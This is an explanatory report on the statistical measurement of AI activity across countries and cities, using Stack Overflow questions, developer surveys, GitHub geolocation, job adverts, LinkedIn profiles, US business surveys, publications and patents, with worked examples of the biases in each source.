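The number of questions posted on Stack Overflow each year fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* attributes part of the early decline to strict moderation, which made it hard for newcomers to post a question without moderators immediately closing it. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as being closed, getting no response or receiving a negative score without explanation. The site's large archive of answers probably also reduced the need for new questions.

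Moderation is a poor explanation for the sudden drop in early 2023, because critics had complained about it for years, but it may have contributed to the later decline. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg argues that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's policy on AI content make it impossible to attribute the whole fall since 2022 to generative AI. The strike began after the period covered by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, so it does not affect their estimate.

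The comparison with mathematics forums and with Russian and Chinese forums is hard to repeat for later years. Chatbots have become much better at mathematics, and capable ones are available in Russia and China, so these forums no longer show what would have happened without AI. AI is probably the main cause of the recent collapse in questions on programming forums, but its exact share is unknown.

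The database leaves out deleted questions, so the total for a month shrinks over time. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862 questions for December 2025, but by August 2026 the database showed only 3,314, or 14% fewer. The newest months therefore look slightly too busy compared with earlier ones. June 2026's questions had more time to be deleted than July's, which may explain part of the apparent rise from 1,076 questions in June to 1,442 in July.

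Unfinished months cause the opposite error. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* reported about 300 questions a month. The full month had 2,910, so the lower figure apparently covered only the first few days.

### What the forum can still measure

Stack Overflow no longer works as a measure of trends in AI activity. A fall in the number of AI questions after 2022 could mean that fewer people were building AI, or that more of them were asking chatbots instead. There are also now too few questions to break down into smaller groups. If 5% of the 808 questions in October 2026 had an AI tag, there would be about 40 worldwide and none from most countries, and chance alone could change the total by a dozen from one month to the next.

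Using the share of questions about AI instead of their number does not solve the problem, because questions about some topics fell more than questions about others. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions and answers about Python and JavaScript fell especially steeply, and that the decline was generally larger for languages with more public code on GitHub, probably because ChatGPT had learned more about them. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs such as AI models on graphics chips, may have increased, although the rise was not statistically significant.

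Suppose AI questions make up 5,000 of the 100,000 posted in a month. Chatbots then reduce AI questions by 40% and all others by 60%, because they are less helpful with AI tools than with other software. The AI share would rise from 5% to 7.3% (3,000 of 41,000), even if developers had as many AI problems as before.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that the number of people answering questions in its sample fell from 7,308 before ChatGPT's release to 3,413 after it. Of these, 4,506 answered only before the release, 2,802 answered both before and after, and 611 answered only after. Some would have stopped anyway, but with so few left, a country can appear to lose expertise when one prolific volunteer loses interest.

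The forum is still useful as a historical record up to November 2022. A researcher could use it to trace when developers took up TensorFlow and PyTorch, or to find which countries' users answered most of the early questions about deep learning. Shares are safer than raw counts even for this period, because the site grew quickly until about 2013 and had begun to shrink by 2018.

Stack Overflow may also begin to produce different traces. In October 2026 it replied to reports of its demise by saying that people now reach its knowledge in other ways, and that developers report asking it more advanced questions. It has also opened a test version of a site where AI agents share solutions with each other. Posts there would reflect agents' activity, as agent-written commits do, so researchers should not add them to the old series.

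### The annual developer survey

Stack Overflow also runs a yearly survey that asks people who write code directly whether they use AI, so its results do not depend on how many questions they post. The respondents are not a random sample, though. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that anyone can take part and that Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly on its own website, blog and email list.

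People who have left Stack Overflow for a chatbot are less likely to respond to its survey. Suppose a country has 100,000 developers. Of the 20,000 who still visit the site, 60% use AI, compared with 90% of the other 80,000, so the true share is 84%. If four-fifths of the survey's respondents are visitors to the site, its estimate will be 66%, and collecting more responses in the same proportions would not correct it. The bias could also go the other way if AI enthusiasts are more willing to answer questions about AI.

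The number of survey responses has fallen along with activity on the forum. The survey had 89,184 responses in 2023, more than 49,000 in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025), and 30,903 in 2026. The sample is still large enough for most purposes, but the people who remain may differ from those who left, which makes comparisons between years less reliable.

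Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. An increase this large is unlikely to come only from changes in who responded. The 2026 figure is harder to compare because the survey question changed. Until 2025 it was about AI in the "development process", but in 2026 it was about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". A programmer who uses a chatbot only to draft emails could truthfully answer no to the earlier question and yes to the new one.

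Some of the AI questions in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received answers from fewer than half of the participants. Of the 14,428 people who gave their view of AI tools, 62% had a favourable one. The survey also found that 87% had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, but most of the 87% trusted it only for low-risk tasks or when they could easily check the result. Of those who answered, 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

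Readers also need to check whom a percentage describes. According to the survey's main page, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a breakdown that adds up to nearly the same figure but appears to cover only daily AI users. If so, and if 70% of respondents were daily users, 56% of all respondents would have used AI for at least an hour a day.

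The survey is most useful for explaining why other traces have changed. In 2026, 70% of respondents said they ask an AI when they need an answer, and 64% said they visit Stack Overflow less often for simple questions. These respondents still use the site enough to have found the survey, so the shift away from it is probably larger among all developers.

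## Assigning AI activity to countries and cities

Job boards and programming sites often don't record where people were when they posted. Researchers have to infer the location from clues, and many posts have none. A country's share of AI activity is therefore often much less certain than the worldwide total.

### What "location" means in each source

A job advert's location is normally the workplace the employer names. Lightcast searches the text for place names and saves one location per advert, so an advert for an engineer in "Lyon or Grenoble" counts in only one of those cities. It uses Google's mapping service to find the location's coordinates, which determine the city and region. Some employers name their head office even if the job is elsewhere.

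A profile shows the location its owner last entered, which may be out of date. According to *GitHub data*, OECD.AI uses the latest location available when it collects the data, so updating a profile can also change where a person's earlier work is counted. If a developer wrote AI code in Pune for three years, then moved to Berlin and updated her profile, OECD.AI would count all her earlier work as German.

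GitHub uses IP addresses, which identify the network a computer is using, to assign coding activity to countries in its public dataset, the Innovation Graph. A developer's recorded location changes when they move, but a developer in Shanghai who connects through a server in Singapore will appear to be in Singapore. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, discusses a draft workshop report in *IP geolocation is hard* (2026). According to the report, a single technical fix is unlikely to work for every use.

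Email domains are the weakest clue to location. An address ending in ".fr" suggests France, but one ending in ".com" could be from anywhere. The ending ".ai" belongs to Anguilla, a small Caribbean island, but AI companies around the world use it, so matching every national ending to its country would wrongly assign their activity to Anguilla.

Profiles and IP addresses usually agree for people who state a location, as Daniotti and colleagues found on GitHub.

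### Turning free text into places

GitHub users can type anything they like as their location. *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026) gives "Montréal, QC", "Montreal, Canada" and "MTL" as three entries for one city. Turning such entries into places usually takes five steps:

1. Remove bots and the accounts of organisations.
2. Send each distinct entry to a geocoder, a service that matches text to places on a map.
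3. Set rules for ambiguous entries, such as names that several places share.
4. Look for other clues about people who are still missing.
5. Check a random sample of the results.

In *Open Source Development Around the World*, Mombach, Valente and colleagues (2018) tried to assign 6,044 popular software projects to countries using the locations their owners had given. A script that searched for English country names placed 47% of them. Mombach then read the remaining entries and placed another 42% by hand, including a project at "Broadcasting House, London". The other 11% had entries that didn't identify a single country, such as "The Earth" or "Canada & France". Even a correctly spelled city name can be ambiguous, since Brazil and Portugal each have a Belém.

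Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026), in *Catch-Up and Come Home*, needed a faster way to track developers who move between countries, so they used a language model and web searches to build a dictionary of 1.2 million distinct location entries. If an entry lists several places, they take the first. They assign "georgia" to the country rather than the American state, because other evidence about these users favours the country by about two to one. This rule therefore misplaces perhaps a third of the people who write only "georgia".

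To test the dictionary, Varga and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 random entries without seeing the assigned country. The dictionary was right for 97.6% of entries and 99.7% of users. The figure for users is higher because the errors were in rare entries, such as jokes and fictional places. True accuracy could be slightly lower, since a language model also helped build the dictionary and the two could share mistakes. The test also can't detect people who have moved without updating their profiles.

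For a single project, other sources can fill many of the gaps in location data, though the manual work involved would not be feasible for millions of accounts. *pymatgen* (2026), an account of a free software library for materials science, reports that 124 of its 276 contributors gave no location on GitHub. The project's team page and some manual work supplied countries for 57 of them. The remaining 67 were almost a quarter of all contributors but had made only 5.4% of the accepted changes.

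### Maps of GitHub's developers

Wachs, Schueller and colleagues (2021) mapped GitHub's active developers in *The Geography of Open Source Software*. They began with 1,124,874 accounts with at least 100 commits each in 2019 and 2020. They looked for each account's location in its GitHub profile, then in a linked Twitter account, then in the ending of the email address. They found a country for 587,852 accounts, or 52%, and a region or city for 415,783. Their map covers all open-source software, but the same method would work for AI projects.

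| | Share of located developers, 2021 | Developers per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.6% | 44 |
| China | 5.8% | about 2 |
| Germany | 5.6% | 40 |
| India | 5.4% | about 2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.0% | 44 |
| Switzerland | 1.2% | 84 |
| Iceland | 0.07% | 105 |

Wachs and colleagues list per-head figures only for the top 50 countries, so the figures for China and India are rough calculations from those two countries' shares. The American share was 38.7% in an earlier study of GitHub from 2010. It has since fallen because developers in Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe joined in large numbers, not because Americans left.

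Using email addresses to locate developers affects the per-head ranking of countries. Email addresses supplied the location for 38% of Iceland's developers and 30% of Switzerland's, but only 10% of those in the United States. Without them, Iceland would fall from 105 to about 65 developers per 100,000 people, and Switzerland would drop from second place to fourth. Those lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate, since most people with a Swiss email address probably live in Switzerland. But email addresses identify a larger share of the developers who would otherwise have no known location in some countries than in others.

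Richer countries have more developers per head. Income explained about two-thirds of the variation among all countries, but only 40% among those with incomes of at least $10,000 per person. Ukraine, Brazil and Estonia had more developers than their incomes would predict, while Qatar, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had fewer. A model that also included internet access, population, human development and the sophistication of exports explained about 80% of the variation.

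The Innovation Graph is more recent and does not depend on what people write in their profiles. According to GitHub's *Methodology*, it covers only public activity and omits a country's figure for an activity if fewer than 100 developers there did it. A researcher studying AI could use its file on topic labels. According to Ecosyste.ms' *innovationgraph*, which reproduces GitHub's description of the data, that file covers about 45 to 130 countries and territories, depending on the quarter. The file on developer accounts covers more than 215. None of the files has data below the country level.

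India had more than 26.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Open-Source Collaboration Grows Worldwide*, and IT Brief Australia gives 2.37 million for Australia. India has 11 times as many accounts, but Australia has nearly five times as many per head. The count includes accounts that may no longer be active, according to GitHub's *Developers*. Indian developers uploaded code 44.6 million times that quarter, fewer than two uploads per account, so many accounts probably had no public activity.

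Countries can also be ranked by their number of commits. Xu, Zamora and colleagues (2026), in *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, put the American share of commits in 2025 at 22%. India was second with 9.4%, up from 3.9% in 2019. Singapore had the most commits per person aged 15 to 69, at nearly 20, about two and a half times the rate in the second-placed Netherlands.

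Singapore was only 12th in Wachs and colleagues' ranking. Its developers may have become much more active, but Xu and colleagues also use a different measure, which counts commits to a country's projects as well as commits by its developers. Singapore is also a data-centre hub, so if the locations come from IP addresses, some commits attributed to it may come from people or programs elsewhere.

### Dividing one project among countries

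Suppose the parcel company in Lyon publishes its label-reading software on GitHub. Ten people in three countries make 200 commits to it:

| | France | India | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Commits | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Credit by owner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit by contributor | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Credit by commit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two rows use fractional counting, which splits one item among several countries so that the parts add up to one. Counting by owner suits a study of who controls AI projects. Counting by contributor is better for measuring how many people are involved, and counting by commit is better for measuring the amount of work, as long as people save changes at a similar rate.

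Kaghazgaran, Lubold and Morstatter's *Organizational Artifacts of Code Development* assigns a whole project to a country if more than half its contributors are there. Under this rule, the label reader would count as entirely Indian rather than entirely French, as it does when projects are assigned by the owner's location.

The owner rule works better in some countries than in others. Mombach and colleagues used it, then checked where each project's main developers were. Of the projects with owners in China, 76% had all their main developers there, while 47% of those with owners in Finland had at least one abroad. These were all popular projects, which probably attract more foreign contributors than most.

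OECD.AI uses the commit rule and gives every project the same weight. If a student in Paris makes the only commit to another AI project, France's total rises from 0.6 to 1.6.

For projects with no stars or forks, OECD.AI assumes that the owner did all the work. When it tested this assumption on 10,000 repositories, 88% of those without stars or forks had only one contributor. In repositories with several contributors, 98% of the commits came from people in the owner's country.

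OECD.AI divides commits of unknown origin among countries in the same proportions as commits of known origin. Suppose a project has 200 commits of known origin, including 120 from France and 40 from India, and another 100 from people who give no location. France's share would be 0.6 and India's 0.2. If all 100 commits of unknown origin came from India, its true share would be 140/300, or 0.47.

### What missing locations do to a country's share

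As of June 2022, OECD.AI could find a country for only about 25% of the AI questions and answers on Stack Overflow, according to *Stack Overflow*. Suppose one country has 40% of the posts with a known location, or 10% of all posts. Its true share could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other posts came from that country, to 85%, if all of them did.

lowest share = share located × country's share of located items

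highest share = lowest share + (1 − share located)

The same 40% means something quite different when more of the locations are known:

| | Share located | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI posts on Stack Overflow, June 2022 | 25% | 10% | 85% |
| Contributions to AI projects on GitHub, 2025 | 33.1% | 13% | 80% |
| The same, 2018 | 55% | 22% | 67% |
| Accepted changes to pymatgen | 94.6% | 38% | 43% |

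The extremes are unlikely. Under the modest assumption that people in the country are between half and twice as likely as everyone else to give a location, the country's true share of the Stack Overflow posts is between 25% and 57%. A researcher could narrow this range further by randomly sampling people who gave no location and searching for them elsewhere, as the pymatgen team did for its contributors.

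Missing locations can also distort trends. *GitHub data* suggests that users may be slow to report where they are, which could explain why the share of users with a known location has fallen. If new users in India take longer to add their location than new users elsewhere, India's growth will look too small.

### Language, popularity and access

Even complete location data would leave out people who use other sites. Xu and colleagues exclude mainland China from their rankings because GitHub is unavailable or unreliable there. They list Gitee, a local version of GitLab and Tencent's CODING DevOps as alternatives. The 5.8% share that Wachs and colleagues' map gives China is therefore probably lower than its share of all open-source developers.

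Language creates a similar problem. Stack Overflow's main site is in English, so it favours countries where programmers write English comfortably. A list of English keywords would match "PyTorch" in a Chinese job advert but miss the Chinese term for machine learning.

India, by contrast, has an advantage on programming sites because English is common in its software industry and GitHub is popular there. According to IANS's *India's developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026), one in seven of GitHub's new developers in early 2026 came from India. Job adverts are harder to compare. Lightcast did not cover India when Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) studied the country's demand for AI skills in *AI and Services-Led Growth*, so they used adverts from India's largest job site, which by its own estimate had about 60% of the country's online vacancies.

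Copestake and colleagues found that the share of Indian job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 0.37% in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019. They then compared India with countries in Lightcast's data. The comparison is useful for trends, since demand began to rise sharply at about the same time in several countries. It is less reliable for levels because the Indian adverts come from one site and mostly describe white-collar service jobs in cities, where AI work is more common, while Lightcast combines many sites and kinds of work.

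Access to a platform can change suddenly, and a country's recorded activity can change with it. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that activity in Syria began to grow quickly in late 2025, when GitHub opened more of its features to users there after sanctions were relaxed. Some of the growth may come from people who were already programming and had kept their code elsewhere. Local laws can have a similar effect on job adverts, as Ontario's disclosure rule did.

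### Cities and remote jobs

Remote jobs make it harder to measure AI activity by city. Lightcast's *Remote job postings* explains that most job boards require a physical location even if the employee could work from anywhere. Suppose a company in San Jose advertises 100 AI jobs and lists its address on all of them. If 40 of the jobs are remote and only five of the remote hires live nearby, San Jose is credited with 100 AI postings, but only 65 of the people hired work there.

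Remote jobs may distort city counts of AI adverts more than counts of other adverts. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that American adverts mentioned generative AI more often in occupations with more remote work. It appeared in 6.1% of adverts for technical writers and in 16% of the remote ones. Schubert used city-level data only for secondary checks, partly because a remote advert's location may reveal little about where the person works. A researcher can count remote adverts separately and publish city rankings with and without them. A city whose rank depends on remote adverts may have many head offices rather than many AI workers.

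City counts can also change when a data company improves its geocoding. Lightcast's *Data Methodology* lists a September 2025 switch to Google's geocoding service for Australia and New Zealand, which increased the number of postings.

Even with these problems, the evidence for clustering is strong. Wachs and colleagues measured how unevenly open-source developers are spread across a country's regions, compared with its population:

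concentration = Σᵢ |mᵢ − pᵢ| ÷ [2 × (1 − p_min)]

Here mᵢ is region i's share of the country's developers, pᵢ is its share of the population, and p_min is the population share of the smallest region. A score of 0 means developers are spread exactly like the population, and 1 means they all live in the smallest region. Suppose three regions have 50%, 30% and 20% of the people but 80%, 15% and 5% of the developers. The absolute differences add up to 0.6, and dividing by 1.6 gives a score of about 0.38.

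The average score in European countries was 0.41 for open-source developers, 0.23 for workers in high-tech industries and 0.09 for people with a university education. Some of the gap could be because people in well-known cities are more likely to name their city, while others write only their country.

AI jobs also cluster in a few cities. Copestake and colleagues found Indian demand for AI skills concentrated in Bangalore, Mumbai, Hyderabad, Pune, Chennai and Delhi. In the United States, Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* cites an earlier finding that six coastal metropolitan areas had nearly half of all generative AI job adverts over 11 months. In 2026 CBRE put 37% of American AI jobs in four areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Seattle and Washington, D.C. CBRE counted fewer areas and a different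 set of jobs, so its lower figure doesn't mean that AI work has spread out.

### Totals, per-head figures and shares

The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) uses three measures for each metropolitan area: its share of the state's AI postings, the share of its own postings that ask for AI skills, and a location quotient.

location quotient = AI share of local postings ÷ AI share of national postings

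A quotient of 1 means that the area has the same AI share as the country as a whole. In an invented state with 10,000 AI postings, and a national AI share of 2.5%, the measures might look like this:

| | All postings | AI postings | Share of state's AI postings | Local AI share | Location quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city | 200,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| University city | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 5.0% | 2.0 |
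| Small town | 200 | 10 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 2.0 |

The large city has half the state's AI postings but no special focus on AI. The Atlanta Fed found real examples of this pattern in the Southeast, as well as areas that were both large and specialised. The small town has the same quotient as the university city, but one employer could have posted all ten of its AI adverts. If that employer had posted only five, the quotient would have fallen to about 1.

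Totals are most useful to someone deciding where to recruit or open an office. By that measure, New York is the largest AI hiring market in the United States, according to Allwork.Space's *Silicon Valley still dominates AI hiring* (2026). Shares and location quotients are better for finding places that specialise in AI. In the San Jose area, AI roles are more than six times as common as they are nationally.

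Per-head figures are best for comparing places of different sizes, especially countries. They are less reliable for cities, because job adverts usually give the workplace while population figures count people where they live. Washington, D.C., has many workers who commute from Maryland and Virginia, so its adverts per resident would be too high. The AI share of adverts avoids this problem because AI adverts and total adverts are both counted by workplace.

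Comparisons between places still depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Lightcast found that California had the most AI job postings of any state in 2025, while Washington, D.C., had the highest share of postings in AI, at 4.46%. Washington is a single city, whereas California's figure combines San Jose and San Francisco with farming regions that have few AI jobs. Comparing Washington with other metropolitan areas would be fairer.

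## Comparing the sources and choosing between them

In 2025, American job adverts listed AI skills more than twice as often as German ones, but AI talent made up a larger share of LinkedIn members in Germany than in the United States. Conflicts like this are common because each source records a different event and covers a different group of people. Surveying firms or workers directly about AI can help settle some of them.

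### The four sources side by side

| | Job adverts | Professional profiles | Public code | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event recorded | An employer seeks a worker | A member lists a job or skill | A developer saves a change | A programmer asks for help |
| Builders or users | Both, depending on the keyword list | Both, depending on the skill list | Mostly builders, if the search excludes ordinary software written with AI | Mostly builders |
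| Stock or flow | Flow | Stock | Flow of commits, stock of projects | Flow |
| Main gap | Jobs that employers fill without an online advert | People with no profile or an old one | Private code | Problems that people take to a chatbot |
| Quality of location | Good for most jobs, poor for remote ones | Self-reported, sometimes out of date | Known for about a third of AI contributions | Known for about a quarter of AI posts |
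| Delay | Days | Weeks to years, depending on the member | Almost none for commits, months for country figures | Almost none |
| Access and cost | Mostly paid, with some free summaries | Free summaries, paid individual profiles | Free | Free |

Beech points out that companies that sell job-advert data usually keep their collection and sorting methods private, so outsiders can't verify the results. The National Labor Exchange is a more open alternative for the United States. It takes adverts directly from company websites and state job banks, adds new ones daily and is accessible to researchers. If someone applies a published keyword list to these adverts, others can repeat the count.

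### How five countries rank

Stack Overflow now receives too few questions to rank countries. The other three sources, and two measures of investment in AI companies, put five large countries in quite different orders:

| | AI share of job adverts, 2025 | AI talent share of LinkedIn members, 2025 | Share of open-source developers, 2021 | Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 |
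|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.6% | 0.88% | 24.6% | 1,953 | $285.9 billion |
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | – | 5.0% | 172 | $5.9 billion |
| Germany | 1.1% | 1.15% | 5.6% | 92 | $3.9 billion |
| India | – | 1.01% | 5.4% | 108 | $4.1 billion |
| China | – | – | 5.8% | 161 | $12.4 billion |

The developer shares come from Wachs and colleagues' map, which covers all open-source software. The British advert figure is from Lightcast, and the rest are from Stanford HAI. A dash means this comparison has no figure.

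The sources differ most on China. It is missing from two of the columns and has a small share of the developers, but Stanford HAI ranks it first in the world for AI publications, citations and patent grants. China also released 30 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and one from the United Kingdom. The gap arises mainly because China blocks LinkedIn and many Chinese developers use other sites instead of GitHub, so online traces from Western platforms are a poor basis for ranking China. Private investment figures are also incomplete because they leave out Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion that private investors have put in since 2013.

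Germany and the United States swap places between adverts and profiles partly because the two columns count different skills. Listing ChatGPT alone is enough for an advert to count as an AI advert, but not for a member to count as AI talent.

LinkedIn membership matters as well. If nearly all AI talent in both countries is on LinkedIn, AI talent's share of the workforce is:

AI talent share of workers = AI talent share of members × members ÷ workers

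Germany would then have the larger share only if its ratio of members to workers were at least 77% of the American ratio (0.88 ÷ 1.15).

India does well on totals but poorly per head. It was second in the world for GitHub commits in 2025, and more AI companies received their first recorded funding in India than in Germany. Per million people, however, the United States had roughly 5.7 newly funded AI companies, the United Kingdom 2.5, Germany 1.1, China 0.1 and India 0.07.

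### How well the sources agree

LinkedIn's AI talent concentration and its relative AI skill penetration put Israel, Singapore, Germany, Canada, India and the United States in roughly opposite orders. Their rank correlation is about −0.8, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Six countries are too few for a general conclusion, but both measures come from the same profiles, so people missing from LinkedIn can't explain the difference. Relative skill penetration is measured within occupations, whereas talent concentration covers all members.

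Low agreement between two sources doesn't prove that either is wrong. For example, the interface study found different mixes of skills in European adverts and profiles, but it classified adverts and people by different rules.

Measures based on companies have the same problem. *How to Measure the Geography of AI Adoption and Diffusion?* (Weltevreden, 2026) compares two of them. RankmyAI, the database Weltevreden works with, lists companies whose main business is AI. The data company ISTARI.AI scores how prominently AI features on the websites of companies of all kinds. A city full of banks that use AI could score highly on ISTARI.AI's measure but have hardly any companies in RankmyAI.

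Weltevreden also separates kinds of AI work that tend to happen in different places. Developing the largest models takes so much money and computing power that it is concentrated in a few locations, while a small team can build an app on an existing model almost anywhere. Consultants who help other firms adopt AI often work near their clients. A ranking of places therefore depends on which of these activities its source records best.

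A more direct test would be to link people or firms across two sources and count how many appear in both. Few researchers can do this, because most data providers hide names or sell only summaries.

### Business surveys as an outside check

Business surveys can reach firms that leave no online trace of their AI use. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Every two weeks, the Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million.

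*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025. Only around 20,000 firms, one in ten of those contacted, answered each survey, so the result could be wrong if AI users were more or less likely to reply than other firms. Another 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know. If all of them used AI, the figure would be about 29%.

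In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its question about businesses' AI use. It had asked about use "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, but it now asks about use "in any of its business functions". According to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026), the rate in early 2026 was about double the rate under the old wording. Joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a sudden jump in AI use.

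The change also affected comparisons between industries. Allen reports that measured AI use rose 10.6 percentage points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing, which implies that it went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms were therefore nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report AI use under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Many manufacturers probably use AI in their offices rather than on the production line.

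AI use, as measured by the broader question, has continued to grow. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the survey's results, shows a rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the change to an executive order. The first survey with the new term gave 24.2%, down 0.4 points, and the next gave 25.0%. The figure had fallen by more, 1.4 points, in early February, when the wording stayed the same, so there is no clear sign that the new term affected the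 national figure.

### Why surveys give 18%, 41% and 78%

Allen compares the BTOS with two other American surveys from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What the estimate measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers employed by firms that use AI | 78% |

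The 78% figure weights each firm by its number of employees. Suppose a factory with 1,000 workers uses AI and nine shops with ten workers each do not. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the workers work for a firm that does. Most American firms are small, while those with at least 250 employees employ 56% of the workers and are more likely to use AI.

Allen thinks the surveys differ most likely because of their sampling and units, but weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied employment weights to the BTOS and got 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. Some of the rest may arise because firms answering the BTOS still count only substantial use as AI use, or because executives know more about their firms' AI use. Allen also suggests that executives may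 feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

The executive survey offers a rough check on three of the five countries. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. According to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, the share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The United States therefore leads the United Kingdom and Germany in both this survey and job adverts. Use can still be light where adoption is high, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

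### Matching adverts to the business survey

Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, combined the BTOS with Lightcast's job adverts to find out whether firms that adopt AI go on to advertise fewer jobs. They couldn't see how individual firms had answered the BTOS, so they used the share of firms using AI in each of 72 industries. As a second measure of adoption, they used the share of a firm's own earlier adverts that asked for AI or machine learning skills. Their model was broadly:

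log(new adverts) = β × earlier AI adoption + lasting differences + month effect + error

The coefficient β shows how the number of adverts changes with adoption. The "lasting differences" term covers industry and state when adoption is measured with the BTOS, and the individual firm when it is measured with adverts. Liu and Webber looked at adoption one, three, six and 12 months earlier. Their data ended in November 2025 because the survey question changed.

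Neither measure gave any sign that AI adoption had reduced the number of adverts. Of the eight estimates based on the BTOS, only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it was positive. The estimates based on firms' own adverts were positive at first and almost zero after a year. They implied at most 0.13% more adverts, even if AI had caused the whole increase, which Liu and Webber do not claim. This agreement doesn't mean that the two measures identify the same firms as AI adopters.

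Job adverts and surveys give quite different totals. In 2025, 5.5% of the firms in Lightcast's data had posted an advert for an AI-related job, while about 10% of firms in the BTOS said they used AI. A firm that buys a customer-service chatbot may never need to advertise for an AI specialist. The true gap is probably wider, because the advert figure covers a whole year, compared with two weeks for the survey, and includes only firms that advertise online, which tend to be larger. Using the broader survey question, which gives 18%, also makes the gap much wider.

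It is unknown how many of the firms that advertise AI jobs also report using AI. Among 1,000 firms, 55 might have AI adverts and 100 might report using AI. All 55 could be among the 100, or many of them could have answered no, perhaps because some had advertised for AI engineers but not yet hired any. If the Census Bureau linked each firm's answers to its adverts, researchers could calculate the precision and recall of AI adverts as a sign of adoption. Beech notes that no such link exists.

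The AI share of adverts also depends on how researchers average it. Liu and Webber give 1.6% for all firms, well below the 2.56% in the AI Index for 2025, although both use Lightcast data. Liu and Webber's data also cover earlier years, and their figure appears to be an average across firms, which gives a firm with one advert a month as much weight as a technology company with 1,000.

### Publications and patents

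Publications and patents record inventions and research that may leave no trace in job adverts or public code. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) combined them with profile data for hundreds of companies. ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators* explains how it counted each one:

- For publications, machine learning models identified AI papers in a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles, and ETO matched them to companies by the authors' affiliations.
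- For patents, ETO searched for keywords and the categories that patent offices assign. It counted all the documents for one invention as one patent, even if the company had filed in several countries.
- For workers, it used LinkedIn profiles processed by Revelio Labs. An "AI worker" needed a role in data science or technical research and, where the role required a degree, one in a relevant subject.

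The degree rule makes the worker count stricter than LinkedIn's own, but it can also miss a data scientist who studied physics.

ETO gives each company on a joint paper full credit. If two authors work at Microsoft, one at Pfizer and one at a university, Microsoft and Pfizer each get one paper. Fractional counting by author would give Microsoft half a paper and Pfizer a quarter. Full credit is a reasonable way to tell whether a company does AI research, but adding up the companies' totals would count papers like this one more than once.

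Together, these indicators can reveal differences between companies that a single source would miss. A company with hundreds of AI workers but few papers may use AI mainly in its own products, or it may keep its research secret. Patent counts are also incomplete, since companies don't patent everything they invent.

Patents are also slow to appear. ETO calculates recent patent growth over the last three years with complete data, usually between three and six years ago. A figure calculated in 2026 would cover roughly 2020 to 2023, mostly before the release of ChatGPT. Job adverts are much better for detecting a recent change in a company's priorities.

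ETO archived the dataset in May 2026, and the worker figures date from late 2024, so the dataset is now most useful for historical comparison. ETO advises extreme caution with worker figures for companies outside the United States, partly because LinkedIn is less popular in many other countries. For a Chinese company, the publication count is a safer guide.

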